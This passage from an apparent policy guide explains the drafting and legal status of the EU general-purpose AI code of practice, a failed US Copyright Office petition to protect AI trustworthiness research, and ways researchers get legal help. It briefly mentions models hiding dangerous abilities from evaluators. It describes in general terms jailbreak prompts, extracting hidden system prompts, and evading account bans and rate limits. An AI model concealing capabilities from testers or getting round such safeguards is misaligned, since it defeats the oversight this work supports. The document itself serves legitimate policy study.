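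The chairs presented the *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 14 November and gave participants until 28 November to comment in writing. Participants sent 354 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second draft came out on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline. To read every submission in that time, the chairs would have had to read about 17 a day, including weekends, while rewriting a text that grew from 36 pages to 66.

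The AI Office had expected the third draft in mid-February 2025, but it appeared on 11 March. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* says the chairs wanted more time to take account of comments and make the text legally robust. After another round of comments, the final version came out ten weeks late, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

Participants never voted on the text, so the chairs could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and at times they did. A European standards body, by contrast, has to seek consensus among its members. The chairs' freedom made the nine-month schedule possible, but it also obscures who is responsible for a particular clause, because the AI Office supervised the drafting and companies had to be willing to sign the result.

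### External evaluation from the first draft to the last

One of the most disputed measures was testing of a company's model by outsiders before release. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes the original wording, under which signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties, following the Office's guidance "where available". A company could not have told from this wording how much testing was sufficient or who counted as an expert.

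The third draft made external assessment a separate commitment, with an exception for sufficiently safe models. In the final text, it became part of the wider commitment to analyse risks, with the details in an appendix. A signatory must have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to testing by its own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not score higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*,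 Siméon Campos, who founded the nonprofit SaferAI, gave the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes at once. If the company can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it doesn't have to repeat the whole process for each.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises this exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". The code is looser, because the signatory makes the comparison itself, partly from quick benchmark tests. The exception would still be hard to use for a company's most capable new model, which is likely to score higher than any model the company could use as a reference.

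The other exception applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators early and fails to appoint any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The company may then go ahead without them, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The code also treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, so a company that ran a 20-day call and then a 20-day evaluation would have to start at least eight weeks before release.

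Much of the added detail is technical. Evaluators should get enough access to test the model properly, which may include its internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. A tester who sees only the finished product might take a refusal as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, when it has only learned not to show it. Under the code, evaluators should therefore try to draw out everything the model can do, at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it. After release, signatories must also give some outside researchers free access and may not normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Someone who had never evaluated a model would probably not have thought of these provisions.

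The limits of the Act explain other parts of the code's wording. The first draft named the AI Office as a possible tester, but the final appendix does not. The Act lets the Office evaluate a model only in defined circumstances, such as when a provider's information is insufficient, so having it routinely test models before release would have gone beyond the role legislators gave it. The exception for safer models also fits Article 56, which requires measures to be proportionate to the risk.

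The basic requirement for external evaluation is harder to find in the Act, which is ambiguous on the point. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not mention outsiders. Recital 114, in the Act's non-binding introduction, refers to "internal or independent external testing", whereas the code requires both. The Decoder pointed out in 2024 that the Act did not provide for external audits, and companies that made the same objection were not misreading it. But Article 55 also requires evaluations to follow protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and the chairs could reasonably have concluded that a company testing only its own work falls short of that standard.

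The code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going "beyond best practice", and a machine learning researcher would probably use the phrase the same way. In international standards for medical devices, however, it means what experts generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced method. Signatories have promised to meet the code's more demanding definition, but a glossary in a voluntary code can't change what the phrase means in Article 55.

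### The list of systemic risks

The chairs also had to decide which risks every signatory must assess. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final text lists four, omitting automated research and discrimination for different reasons.

Removing automated AI research from the list of risks was a technical correction. A model that speeds up research does not harm anyone by doing so, but it might lead to a model that people cannot control. The final text therefore treats the ability to automate research as a possible source of risk, and mentions models that create or improve other models in its entry on loss of control.

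The change in how the code treated discrimination depended on the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as the newest one, so a lawyer can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models. In a note added to the second draft, the AI Office reminded readers that the Act itself defines systemic risk and suggested that some of this material might belong in official guidelines instead of the code.

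The third draft moved discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights to a list of risks that companies could consider. Civil society groups and some members of Parliament objected, and the text of the Act supported their objection. Its definition of systemic risk mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and recital 110 includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples.

The final version is a compromise. Signatories must always assess the four named risks. They must also list other possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and the environment, and check each against the three parts of the definition. A company can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, but it must now consider the question first.

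### What adherence to the code proves

Article 55(2), reprinted in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, lets providers rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists. It gives a presumption of conformity only to providers that meet a European harmonised standard, so signing or following the code does not create one. Article 53(4) makes the same distinction for the duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

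Suppose a company gives outside evaluators 20 business days with a model, as the code suggests, and they find nothing wrong. The Commission later argues that Article 55 required a longer test for that risk. If a harmonised standard had specified 20 days, the law would presume that the company had complied, and the Commission would have to rebut that presumption. Under the code alone, the company can offer its adherence as good evidence, which the Commission can weigh against everything else it knows. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states on the first page of its Safety and Security chapter that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

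Lawyers have confused the two as well. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis, says that once the AI Office finds a code adequate, signatories can use their adherence "as a presumption of conformity". This was a misreading because the Act already reserved the presumption for harmonised standards. The mistake is easy to make because the two rules are in consecutive sentences and both help a company show that it has obeyed the law.

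Signing still has practical advantages. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and focus on whether they keep their commitments. A company that does not sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

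The Act was less clear about how a code acquires legal effect. Companies could rely only on an "approved" code, but Article 56 originally described two procedures. In one, the AI Office and a board of member states' representatives assessed whether the code was adequate. In the other, the Commission could approve the code by implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU, a phrase the Act did not define. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggested that general validity might bind companies that had never signed the code, much as the German government can extend a wage agreement to a whole industry, but acknowledged that a narrower reading was also defensible.

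The Commission first implied that approving the code required an implementing act. Eight days after publishing the code, it said that an adequacy assessment would be enough, and the assessment followed on 1 August 2025. A year later, legislators removed the option of approval by implementing act in the Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act and was published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its introduction explains that codes don't need such approval because they have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The phrase "general validity" was no longer in Article 56, so the debate over it ended.

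The Omnibus did not amend Article 55, which still refers to an "approved" code although Article 56 no longer contains an approval procedure. The introduction makes clear that an adequate code is enough, but it cites Article 54(2), which covers the representatives that foreign companies appoint in the EU. The drafters almost certainly meant Article 55(2).

It was also unclear whether the EU had one code or three. Article 56 lets providers of less powerful models limit themselves to the Article 53 duties, but it does not address whether a company can sign only the safety chapter. xAI did so, and the Commission accepted its signature but said that xAI would have to show by other means that it met its transparency and copyright duties.

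### Objections from companies and civil society

Model providers argued that the code should not go beyond what the Act expressly requires. Meta refused to sign and claimed that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said some measures went far beyond the scope of the Act. The code's requirement for external evaluators gives that complaint some support. But a company that thinks the code requires too much can decline to sign and prove its compliance another way.

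The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). This is wrong as a claim about the law, because signing is voluntary. It is fairer as a description of commercial pressure, because companies that don't sign can expect closer scrutiny.

Providers were also a small minority of the participants. Even if all 26 of the code's first signatories had taken part, they would have made up less than 3 percent of the roughly 1,000 people and organisations involved. But the code was not decided by vote, and providers had a series of separate workshops with the chairs that other participants did not have. Civil society groups complained that these workshops gave companies privileged access.

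The Commission answered that providers are the "main addressees" of the code, a phrase from its July 2024 invitation to participants. Article 56 supports that answer, since it lets the AI Office invite providers "to participate" while other groups "may support the process". Providers also know best how their models work, but they had the most to gain from weaker commitments, and workshop minutes can't show how much a company influenced the chairs. The AI Office shared those minutes with all participants, and before the last round the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

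Critics who thought the code had become weaker could point to its list of risks and to the removal of its performance indicators. The second draft included examples of indicators, which would have let outsiders measure a company's progress. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them and told participants not to expect any in the final version. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The change was lawful, because Article 56 calls for indicators only "as appropriate". Whether it weakened the code depends on how good the indicators would have been. A poor one, such as the number of tests a company runs, would reward many shallow tests over a few good ones.

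The drafts got weaker in some ways but stronger in others. The final text, for example, protects outside researchers from legal retaliation if they follow its rules on testing and disclosure. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises the external evaluation requirement and the duty to publish summaries of safety reports, and notes that several companies had yet to release any safety framework.

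### The missing European standard

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act is a product safety law, and that such laws rely heavily on harmonised standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request, and their joint committee JTC 21 handles AI. Researchers usually join through their own country's standards body. The work can take years, but a harmonised standard has more legal force than the code.

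Work on technical standards for general-purpose models has hardly begun. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a tool for companies to use "while external bodies develop the technical standards". That was the plan in the Act, but the Commission left general-purpose models out of its 2023 request to the standards bodies and still had not asked for a standard on them when the code took effect. JTC 21 has been working on standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants.

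Even those standards are late. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, partly because companies had no standards to follow. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on time, with a code of practice available. This is a point in favour of giving the drafting to a small group of experts, although the comparison is not quite fair because the standards bodies have to cover a much wider range of products.

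The research organization METR (2025) published a template that companies can use to write a safety framework. It follows the code's structure, with sections on risk assessment, security and outside assessors. METR based an earlier version on the code's third draft and updated it a month after the final text came out. The template is in the public domain, so companies can copy it and fill in the details. Adopting the template does not prove compliance, because a company still has to carry out what its framework describes.

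### The code in 2026

Kroet reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had still signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were still not on the list. Signatories have set up a task force, which the AI Office chairs, to agree on how to apply the code.

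The Commission can now fine providers, but models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Campos expected the AI Office to begin gradually and focus on certain areas first, because companies can't change their practices immediately.

The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office detailed powers to inspect premises, demand documents and impose daily penalties. These powers apply to AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) when the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the product. They also apply to AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission's powers over the models themselves come from other parts of the Act.

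The Omnibus also changed who assesses whether a code is adequate. The AI Office and the board of member states used to do this together. Now the Commission decides, after taking "utmost account" of the board's opinion.

The European Commission has since used a similar process for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. The Commission says Meta has signed this one, which suggests that the company objected to the first code's contents and not to codes in general.

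The safety chairs asked the Commission to review their chapter about every two years and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. They also recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and giving it staff whose job is to follow the latest AI research, since the existing staff were always working to urgent deadlines.

Their most specific warning was about how many companies the chapter would cover. They had written it assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have duties for systemic risk, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria or make it easier for providers to contest the presumption of systemic risk. Otherwise, commitments designed for companies with their own evaluation teams will also become the standard way for much smaller developers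 to show compliance.

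## Asking an agency to change a rule

A legislature can change a bill for any reason that wins enough votes. California's legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 partly to satisfy critics and partly to save money, and they didn't have to prove that either reason was sound. An agency has much less freedom when it makes binding rules, a procedure called rulemaking. It needs authority from a statute and a written record of comments and evidence, and the evidence has to meet the statute's test. If it doesn't, the agency has to refuse the request, even if its officials consider it good policy.

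A company that objects to a federal rule can usually ask a judge to strike it down on the grounds that the agency exceeded its powers or had no reasoned basis for its decision. A letter with hundreds of signatures may persuade a senator, but an agency usually needs to know how a specific rule affected specific people.

AI researchers ran into these limits in 2024, when they asked the US Copyright Office to protect people who test AI models for bias and other harmful outputs.

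### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. The encryption on a DVD is one such measure. A film scholar who breaks the encryption to quote a scene may violate section 1201 even if quoting the scene is lawful.

Congress created a procedure for such cases. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular classes of works for the next three years, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's recommendation in the ninth of these proceedings, lists four requirements for an exemption:

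1. The class includes at least some works protected by copyright.
2. The use that people want to make of those works is likely to be lawful under copyright law. A plausible argument is not enough.
3. The ban in section 1201 causes the harm, as opposed to market trends or other laws.
4. The ban is harming lawful users, or probably will within three years.

The evidence must show that the petitioners more likely than not meet these requirements. For the fourth, mere inconvenience does not count, and the Register also weighs five statutory factors, including the ban's effect on research and the effect of circumvention on the market for copyrighted works.

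The Librarian can't grant some requests, however good the evidence. An exemption can't excuse anyone from a contract or from another statute, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It also can't allow people to distribute tools designed mainly to break access controls, which other parts of section 1201 prohibit.

### The petition and the word "trustworthiness"

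In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He proposed no wording for the rule, filed nothing in the first round of comments and did not take part in the hearing. The Copyright Office received eleven petitions for new or expanded exemptions, according to the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal of rules. It grouped them into seven classes, with Weiss's petition as Class 4.

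The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, supplied the missing text, basing it on an existing exemption for good-faith security research. That exemption already covered many attempts to find security flaws in AI models, so IPWatchdog's headline, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), is misleading. The dispute was about research on other flaws. Testing whether a chatbot gives women worse financial advice, for example, might not count as security research.

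The Council's first draft would have protected "good-faith AI alignment research". A group of academics, represented by Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, recommended "trustworthiness" instead because it was more common and had a broader definition, and the Council adopted the change. AI researchers generally use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, and an official from outside the field might not know whether it covered racial bias or fake sexual images. "Trustworthiness" was easier to look up. In a memo after a meeting with the Office, the petitioners pointed out that the term appeared in a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an international technical standard and several executive orders (Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4*, 2024).

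Two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that the proposed purposes were "effectively without any limit at all". The Register disagreed. The studies in the record used much the same methods whatever kind of harmful output the researchers were looking for, so she was willing to treat the studies as one kind of research.

A worse problem was that the proposed text covered only research on a "lawfully acquired device or machine", or on a computer system "with the authorization of the owner or operator". The Council had copied these conditions from the security exemption, where they make sense because a security researcher can buy a phone and take it apart. But nearly all the evidence concerned online services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, which run on computers the researchers don't own. The researchers complained that the companies did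 not authorise their work. The text would have excluded researchers whom a company had banned and protected those who already had permission and so didn't need an exemption.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register has to consult, supported an exemption but wanted to remove both conditions. The Register called this a "dramatic expansion" of past practice. Earlier exemptions were for people with lawful access to a work or device, and this one would have applied mainly to other companies' servers. She would also have had to consider what it costs a company to run a model for people it has tried to exclude.

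The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the petitioners, writing that good-faith research on harmful AI outputs "should be similarly exempted", as security research already was. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in favour, while asking for clear signs of good faith in any exemption. Both letters suggested widening the existing security exemption, but no one had petitioned for that. The Register later gave this as one reason for refusing NTIA's request to interpret the security exemption more broadly.

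### Testing the evidence

The petition easily met the first two requirements. An AI service contains several programs, such as its user interface and its filters, and copyright probably protects at least some of them. It is unsettled whether copyright protects the models themselves, but the Register did not need to decide that. She also found that the research was probably lawful. If it involved any copying that would otherwise infringe, all four fair use factors would favour the researchers. Their purpose differed from the companies', they studied functional code, they needed to reproduce very little of it, and their papers would not compete with the products.

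The petition failed because the Register did not find that section 1201 was causing the researchers' difficulties. They had named three kinds of technical measure that hindered their work, and the Register concluded that working around them probably did not violate section 1201.

| Measure | How it restricts research | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | A banned researcher can't log in | A login does control access, but using valid login details is not circumvention, even if the company's terms forbid it |
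| Rate limit | A researcher can send only so many requests in a given time | The limit makes users wait and does not ask for anything like a key |
| Guardrails (training and filters that block harmful outputs) | The model refuses to produce the outputs under study | Countless ordinary prompts get through, and the system processes a prompt written to defeat the guardrails like any other |

The Register's conclusion on accounts has the most legal support, because most federal trial courts that have considered the question agree with her. She noted that breaking into a login system would be different. Less case law supported her view of guardrails, and NTIA partly disagreed with it. Companies often give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and train it not to reveal them. NTIA argued that a researcher who tricks the model into revealing these instructions has bypassed a measure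 that controls access to a work.

NTIA's example fits the statute better than most of the petitioners' examples because it identifies a specific text behind the barrier. Ordinary prompts reach the chatbot, but that doesn't undercut the example, because they don't reveal the hidden text. However, the statute describes a measure that gives people access when they apply information or a process with the copyright owner's authority, and it is hard to say what that information or process would be here. The statute is ambiguous on this point, and neither agency misread it.

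The Register also refused for the simpler reason that, even with an exemption, a company could still suspend a researcher's account, limit requests or change its model halfway through a study. Those powers come from the company's terms of service and its control of its own computers. The petitioners themselves had cited a paper by Longpre and others warning that legal safe harbours "still do not prevent account suspensions".

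The evidence of harm had the same weakness:

- One team, testing how well chatbots resist attempts to defeat their guardrails, left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiments because repeated attempts led to account suspension. This showed that suspensions limit research. The team did not say that section 1201 had deterred it, and it tested OpenAI, Microsoft and Google chatbots without reporting any trouble.
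- Midjourney banned an artist who was studying whether its model reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts, lost those too, and still finished the project. The company added a threat of legal action to its terms, but the threat concerned users who violate intellectual property rights and did not mention section 1201.
- The paper by Longpre and others offered Weiss's petition as a sign that section 1201 was holding back research. The Register answered that filing a petition can't be evidence of the harm it alleges.

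The academics had also submitted an open letter, signed by more than 350 AI researchers and professionals, about the legal risks of independent testing. The signatories complained that this work lacked the protection that security research has. In their August memo, the petitioners explained that this referred to the security exemption under section 1201, "among other things". The letter was therefore weak evidence that section 1201 was deterring research, because a signatory might instead have been worried about the hacking statute, a breach-of-contract claim or losing an account. An account from one researcher who abandoned a project because a lawyer had warned her about section 1201 would have been more useful than another hundred signatures.

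### The petitioners' answer

The petitioners had anticipated much of this before the ruling. They agreed in the memo that terms of service are not a technical measure, but said that companies enforce those terms with technical measures, such as filters and rate limits. They added that the statute defines circumvention broadly enough to include avoiding or bypassing a measure, and that the Office had granted related exemptions without demanding lawsuits or threatening letters as proof of harm. The Register accepted that such proof is not always necessary, but said its absence mattered when she doubted that a claim under section 1201 could succeed.

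NTIA made a better argument about causation, that two barriers can deter the same researcher. Someone willing to risk a company ban and the loss of a $20 subscription might still be deterred by section 1201, because violating it may carry a much larger penalty than breaking a user agreement. The statute lets a court award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every prompt in a 10,000-prompt experiment as a separate act, damages would be between $2 million and $25 million.

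This answers the claim that an exemption would have been useless, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence that researchers had given up projects because of section 1201. The Register reasonably described the statements about a "chilling effect" as vague, and the statute required the petitioners to show more than an understandable fear.

### How far the refusal helped researchers

As a fallback, the petitioners had asked the Office to say so explicitly if the measures they had listed were outside section 1201, and NTIA asked for the same. The Register did so over eight pages. Harley Geiger, who had represented the Hacking Policy Council, and Tanvi Chopra called the reasoning "actually good news" in a post for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. They told researchers that opening new accounts after a ban, working around rate limits and using prompts to get past guardrails do not, by themselves,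 violate section 1201.

That is a fair summary, but it is stronger than the ruling. The Register wrote that these methods were "unlikely" to fall under section 1201 on the evidence she had, and added that she was not approving them. Later in the post, Geiger and Chopra write more carefully that researchers "may not be liable". The Register's recommendation doesn't bind courts, and after *Loper Bright* judges need not defer to it. A researcher sued by a company could cite it as a well-argued opinion from the government's copyright specialists, but an exemption would itself have been a defence.

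In some ways, though, the opinion is more useful than the exemption the petitioners had drafted. It doesn't expire after three years and has no condition about authorisation. The Register also worried that granting an exemption without proof that section 1201 applied would imply that everyone outside the exemption was breaking the law. An academic exemption, for instance, might have made the same test look illegal when a journalist ran it.

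Geiger and Chopra also warned that section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security, and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might apply to some methods that section 1201 does not cover.

### Evidence that changed a rule

Scholars in the humanities did better in the same proceeding. An existing exemption let university researchers break the encryption on films and e-books to analyse large collections by computer. But researchers at other universities could use a collection only to collaborate on a project or check its results. The Authors Alliance, the American Association of University Professors and a group of library associations asked the Office to let them use it for independent projects too.

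They attached letters about work that the restriction was holding back. Lauren Tilton and Taylor Arnold wanted to study fifty years of television history using recordings from several institutions. Henry Alexander Wermer-Colan of Temple University wanted to share a collection of banned books with researchers elsewhere, even when Temple could not support a direct collaboration. Publishers objected that wider sharing would reduce the value of their works.

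Testimony from the University of Rochester's library helped to answer that objection. A witness explained that outside researchers needed an invitation to a particular research group, worked with the films on the university's secure servers and could not download them. The Register quoted this testimony at length and based her recommendation on the same distinction between access and copies. Universities may now give researchers at other nonprofit institutions access to a collection for their own projects, but may not send them copies. She wrote that the changes rested on the petition, the comments and the hearing testimony, so the scholars' influence on the rule is well documented.

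Causation was easier for the scholars to show, since decrypting a DVD is plainly circumvention. But they also connected each part of their request to a named project and to the wording in the rule that blocked it. According to the Association of Research Libraries (ARL 2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing the exemption in the next proceeding.

A refusal need not be final. In 2021 the Register of Copyrights rejected a request to let people bypass software locks to repair commercial and industrial equipment, because there was too little evidence. The petitioners returned in 2024 with examples from four kinds of equipment. She recommended an exemption for commercial food preparation equipment in shops and restaurants, such as soft-serve ice cream machines, and refused the rest of the request for lack of evidence.

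### Safe harbours and the next proceeding

An AI company can give researchers much of what the Copyright Office could not. In a safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. It can also promise not to suspend their accounts, which no exemption could have required. Such a promise can settle the section 1201 question, because the statute defines circumvention as acting "without the authority of the copyright owner". But the promise doesn't bind other companies. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, told the Office that a model's owner may welcome testing while another business that runs a copy of the model does not.

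Soon after the 2024 ruling, when Geiger and Chopra wrote, most companies' policies on reporting flaws still excluded problems unrelated to security. Signatories to the EU code of practice have since promised legal protection to outside researchers who follow the code's rules. Geiger and Chopra reported that the Justice Department was exploring protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for people who disclose AI flaws. They urged researchers to ask for similar protection when Congress renewed a 2015 law that shields organisations sharing information about cyberattacks.

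The Register had suggested that Congress might act on AI research. In June 2026, the House passed a bill, H.R. 6028, that would instead change who runs the Copyright Office. According to Techdirt's *copyright office* page, the bill would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Office, transfer several powers to the Register, and let the president appoint the Register with the Senate's approval. It would need the Senate's agreement to become law.

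The next proceeding in the three-year cycle has begun. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and the Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. That page names only one class, on repair, so it is unclear from the page whether AI research is among the other nine. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Under the Office's filing instructions, anyone can express general support in up to 5,000 characters, but the legal and factual case for an exemption goes on a longer form of up to 25 pages, with documents attached.

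A new petition on AI research would probably have a better chance if it concerned models that run on devices people own. Suppose a researcher buys a home assistant that contains an encrypted AI model and wants to test whether it recognizes some accents less accurately than others. Breaking the encryption would probably be circumvention, and the security exemption might not cover research on bias. The company could not stop the test by closing an account. The Council's 2024 text, with its condition about lawfully acquired devices, would have suited this case, but the petitioners gave the Register no examples of research on such devices.

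## Getting legal help and judging whether it works

The Hacking Policy Council had a lawyer, Harley Geiger, to argue for its petition on AI research. Researchers who comment on a bill in their own time usually have to find help themselves, as Leo Gao did when he asked a law professor about SB 1047. The sources of help differ in cost, in speed and in which mistakes they can catch.

| Source of help | Cost to the researcher | Speed | Independence | Errors it can catch |
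|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' explainer | Free | Minutes | Low | Overlooked duties and definitions |
| Scholarly commentary | Usually free | Hours to read, months to write | Fairly high | Treating an ambiguous text as clear |
| Lawyer on staff | None, but the employer pays a salary | Often the same day | Low on the employer's own campaigns | Misused legal terms, outdated versions, lobbying limits |
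| Outside lawyer | Hourly fees | Days | High | Personal legal risk, clauses an opponent could defeat |
| Fellowship | Months of work, often paid | Months | Depends on the funder and host | Wrong ideas about how an institution works |
| Weekend event with lawyers | A weekend | Days | Depends on the task | Technical claims a court could not use |
| Joint paper | Months of work | Months or years | Fairly high | Terms that change meaning between fields |
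| Language model | Free or a subscription | Seconds | No client, but may defer to the user | Missed cross-references, clauses that contradict each other |

### Explainers and commentaries

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* names no author or date, but it mentions the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, so it must describe the bill after the August amendments. It numbers each section it describes, which makes it easy to check. It also correctly separates fines from injunctions, which Brookings and Consumer Watchdog failed to do.

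The summary ends with a list of "Important points" in the bill's favour, and its mistakes make the bill look milder than it was:

- It mentions fines of $50,000 for auditors, cluster operators and breaches of the whistleblower rules, but leaves out the size of the main penalty against developers, which could be hundreds of times larger.
- Its closing list says the bill put no obligations on anyone except developers and cluster operators, apart from a rule against contractors punishing whistleblowers. But the summary's own section on enforcement says courts could fine auditors who knowingly broke the auditing rules.
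- It says judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause" of the harm. This is a forecast in the middle of a list of definitions, and like Gao's reading of the bill, it favours developers.

Opponents' explainers leaned against the bill, as the Chamber of Progress's did on perjury. Reading one explainer from each side is a quick way to find the disputed clauses, but the reader still has to look up those clauses in the bill.

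The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI (2026), launched a scholarly commentary, the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, with the University of Cambridge. For each provision, the contributors try to identify what is clear, what is ambiguous and the best arguments on each side, and they say if they prefer one reading. A researcher who had only read campaigners' summaries would learn most from the discussion of ambiguities, because campaigners have little reason to mention them.

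The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, also advised the European AI Office on the safety chapter of the code of practice. That gave him unusual knowledge of the subject, but it means the commentary will sometimes have to assess a text he worked on.

### Lawyers on staff and specialist institutes

A lawyer inside a safety organisation can read a draft before anyone outside sees it. Nathan Calvin, who did this kind of work on SB 1047 and SB 53, described SB 1047's penalties more accurately than several outside commentators. But he was also campaigning for the bill, so a researcher who wanted the best case against it needed to ask someone else.

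An organisation's lawyer represents the organisation, not the people who work there. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney–client privilege can protect what employees tell their company's lawyers. But the privilege belongs to the company, which can choose to disclose the conversation. A researcher who is thinking of reporting her employer to a regulator should therefore talk to her own lawyer.

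Few small groups can afford specialists in every area of law they deal with. LawAI drafts model legislation, reviews proposals and briefs legislative staff. LawAI grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and spent $5.1 million, about 71 percent of it on staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Donors pay for much of this work, and LawAI offers consulting to governments, universities and industry.

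In 2025, LawAI argued that a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws raised problems under the Senate's Byrd Rule, which lets senators strip certain budget bills of provisions that have little to do with the budget. This shows what a specialist can add, since a machine learning researcher would probably have considered the moratorium's effect on state laws and never thought about Senate procedure. The argument was still a forecast, and the Senate's adviser on procedure let a revised version of the moratorium go forward before senators voted it down.

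Individual lawyers also offer informal help. Hernandez, who works on AI safety, runs free sessions on making technical research understandable to lawyers and regulators. A session can show a researcher which parts of a paper a lawyer would misunderstand, but it doesn't replace advice from a lawyer licensed to practise where the problem arises.

### Fellowships

LawAI's research fellowships mainly teach lawyers about AI rather than teaching AI researchers about law, though one of the alumni featured in its annual report is an economist. LawAI received 6,089 applications for the fellowships in 2025, up from 638 in 2024. Its advertisement for the *2026 Summer Research Fellowship* offers graduate law students, professionals and academics $1,500 to $2,400 a week for ten weeks.

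LawAI reports that two of its former research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and that two more scholars and a former summer fellow had accepted jobs there for 2026. Fellows on the EU track gave an average score of 9.6 when asked how likely they were to recommend the programme. These figures show that fellows liked the programme and that the AI Office wants people with this background, but they don't measure how much anyone learned. With thousands of applicants, LawAI can choose people who would have found good jobs anyway. It could better estimate the programme's effect by comparing its fellows with applicants who only just missed a place.

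Other fellowships put technical people into government. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with relevant expertise in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Fellows can learn things that aren't written in any statute, such as which office will refuse to enforce a new rule. Green-Lowe's group had to try drafting a bill before it learned this about NIST.

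It is harder to judge whether these programmes are independent. Horizon has received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety groups, and critics objected in 2023 that this gave one set of donors too much influence over AI policy. A fellow can still give accurate advice, but the office should know who funds the programme. The number of fellows a programme places measures its reach but doesn't show whether the bills they worked on contained fewer mistakes.

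### The AI Safety Law-a-Thon

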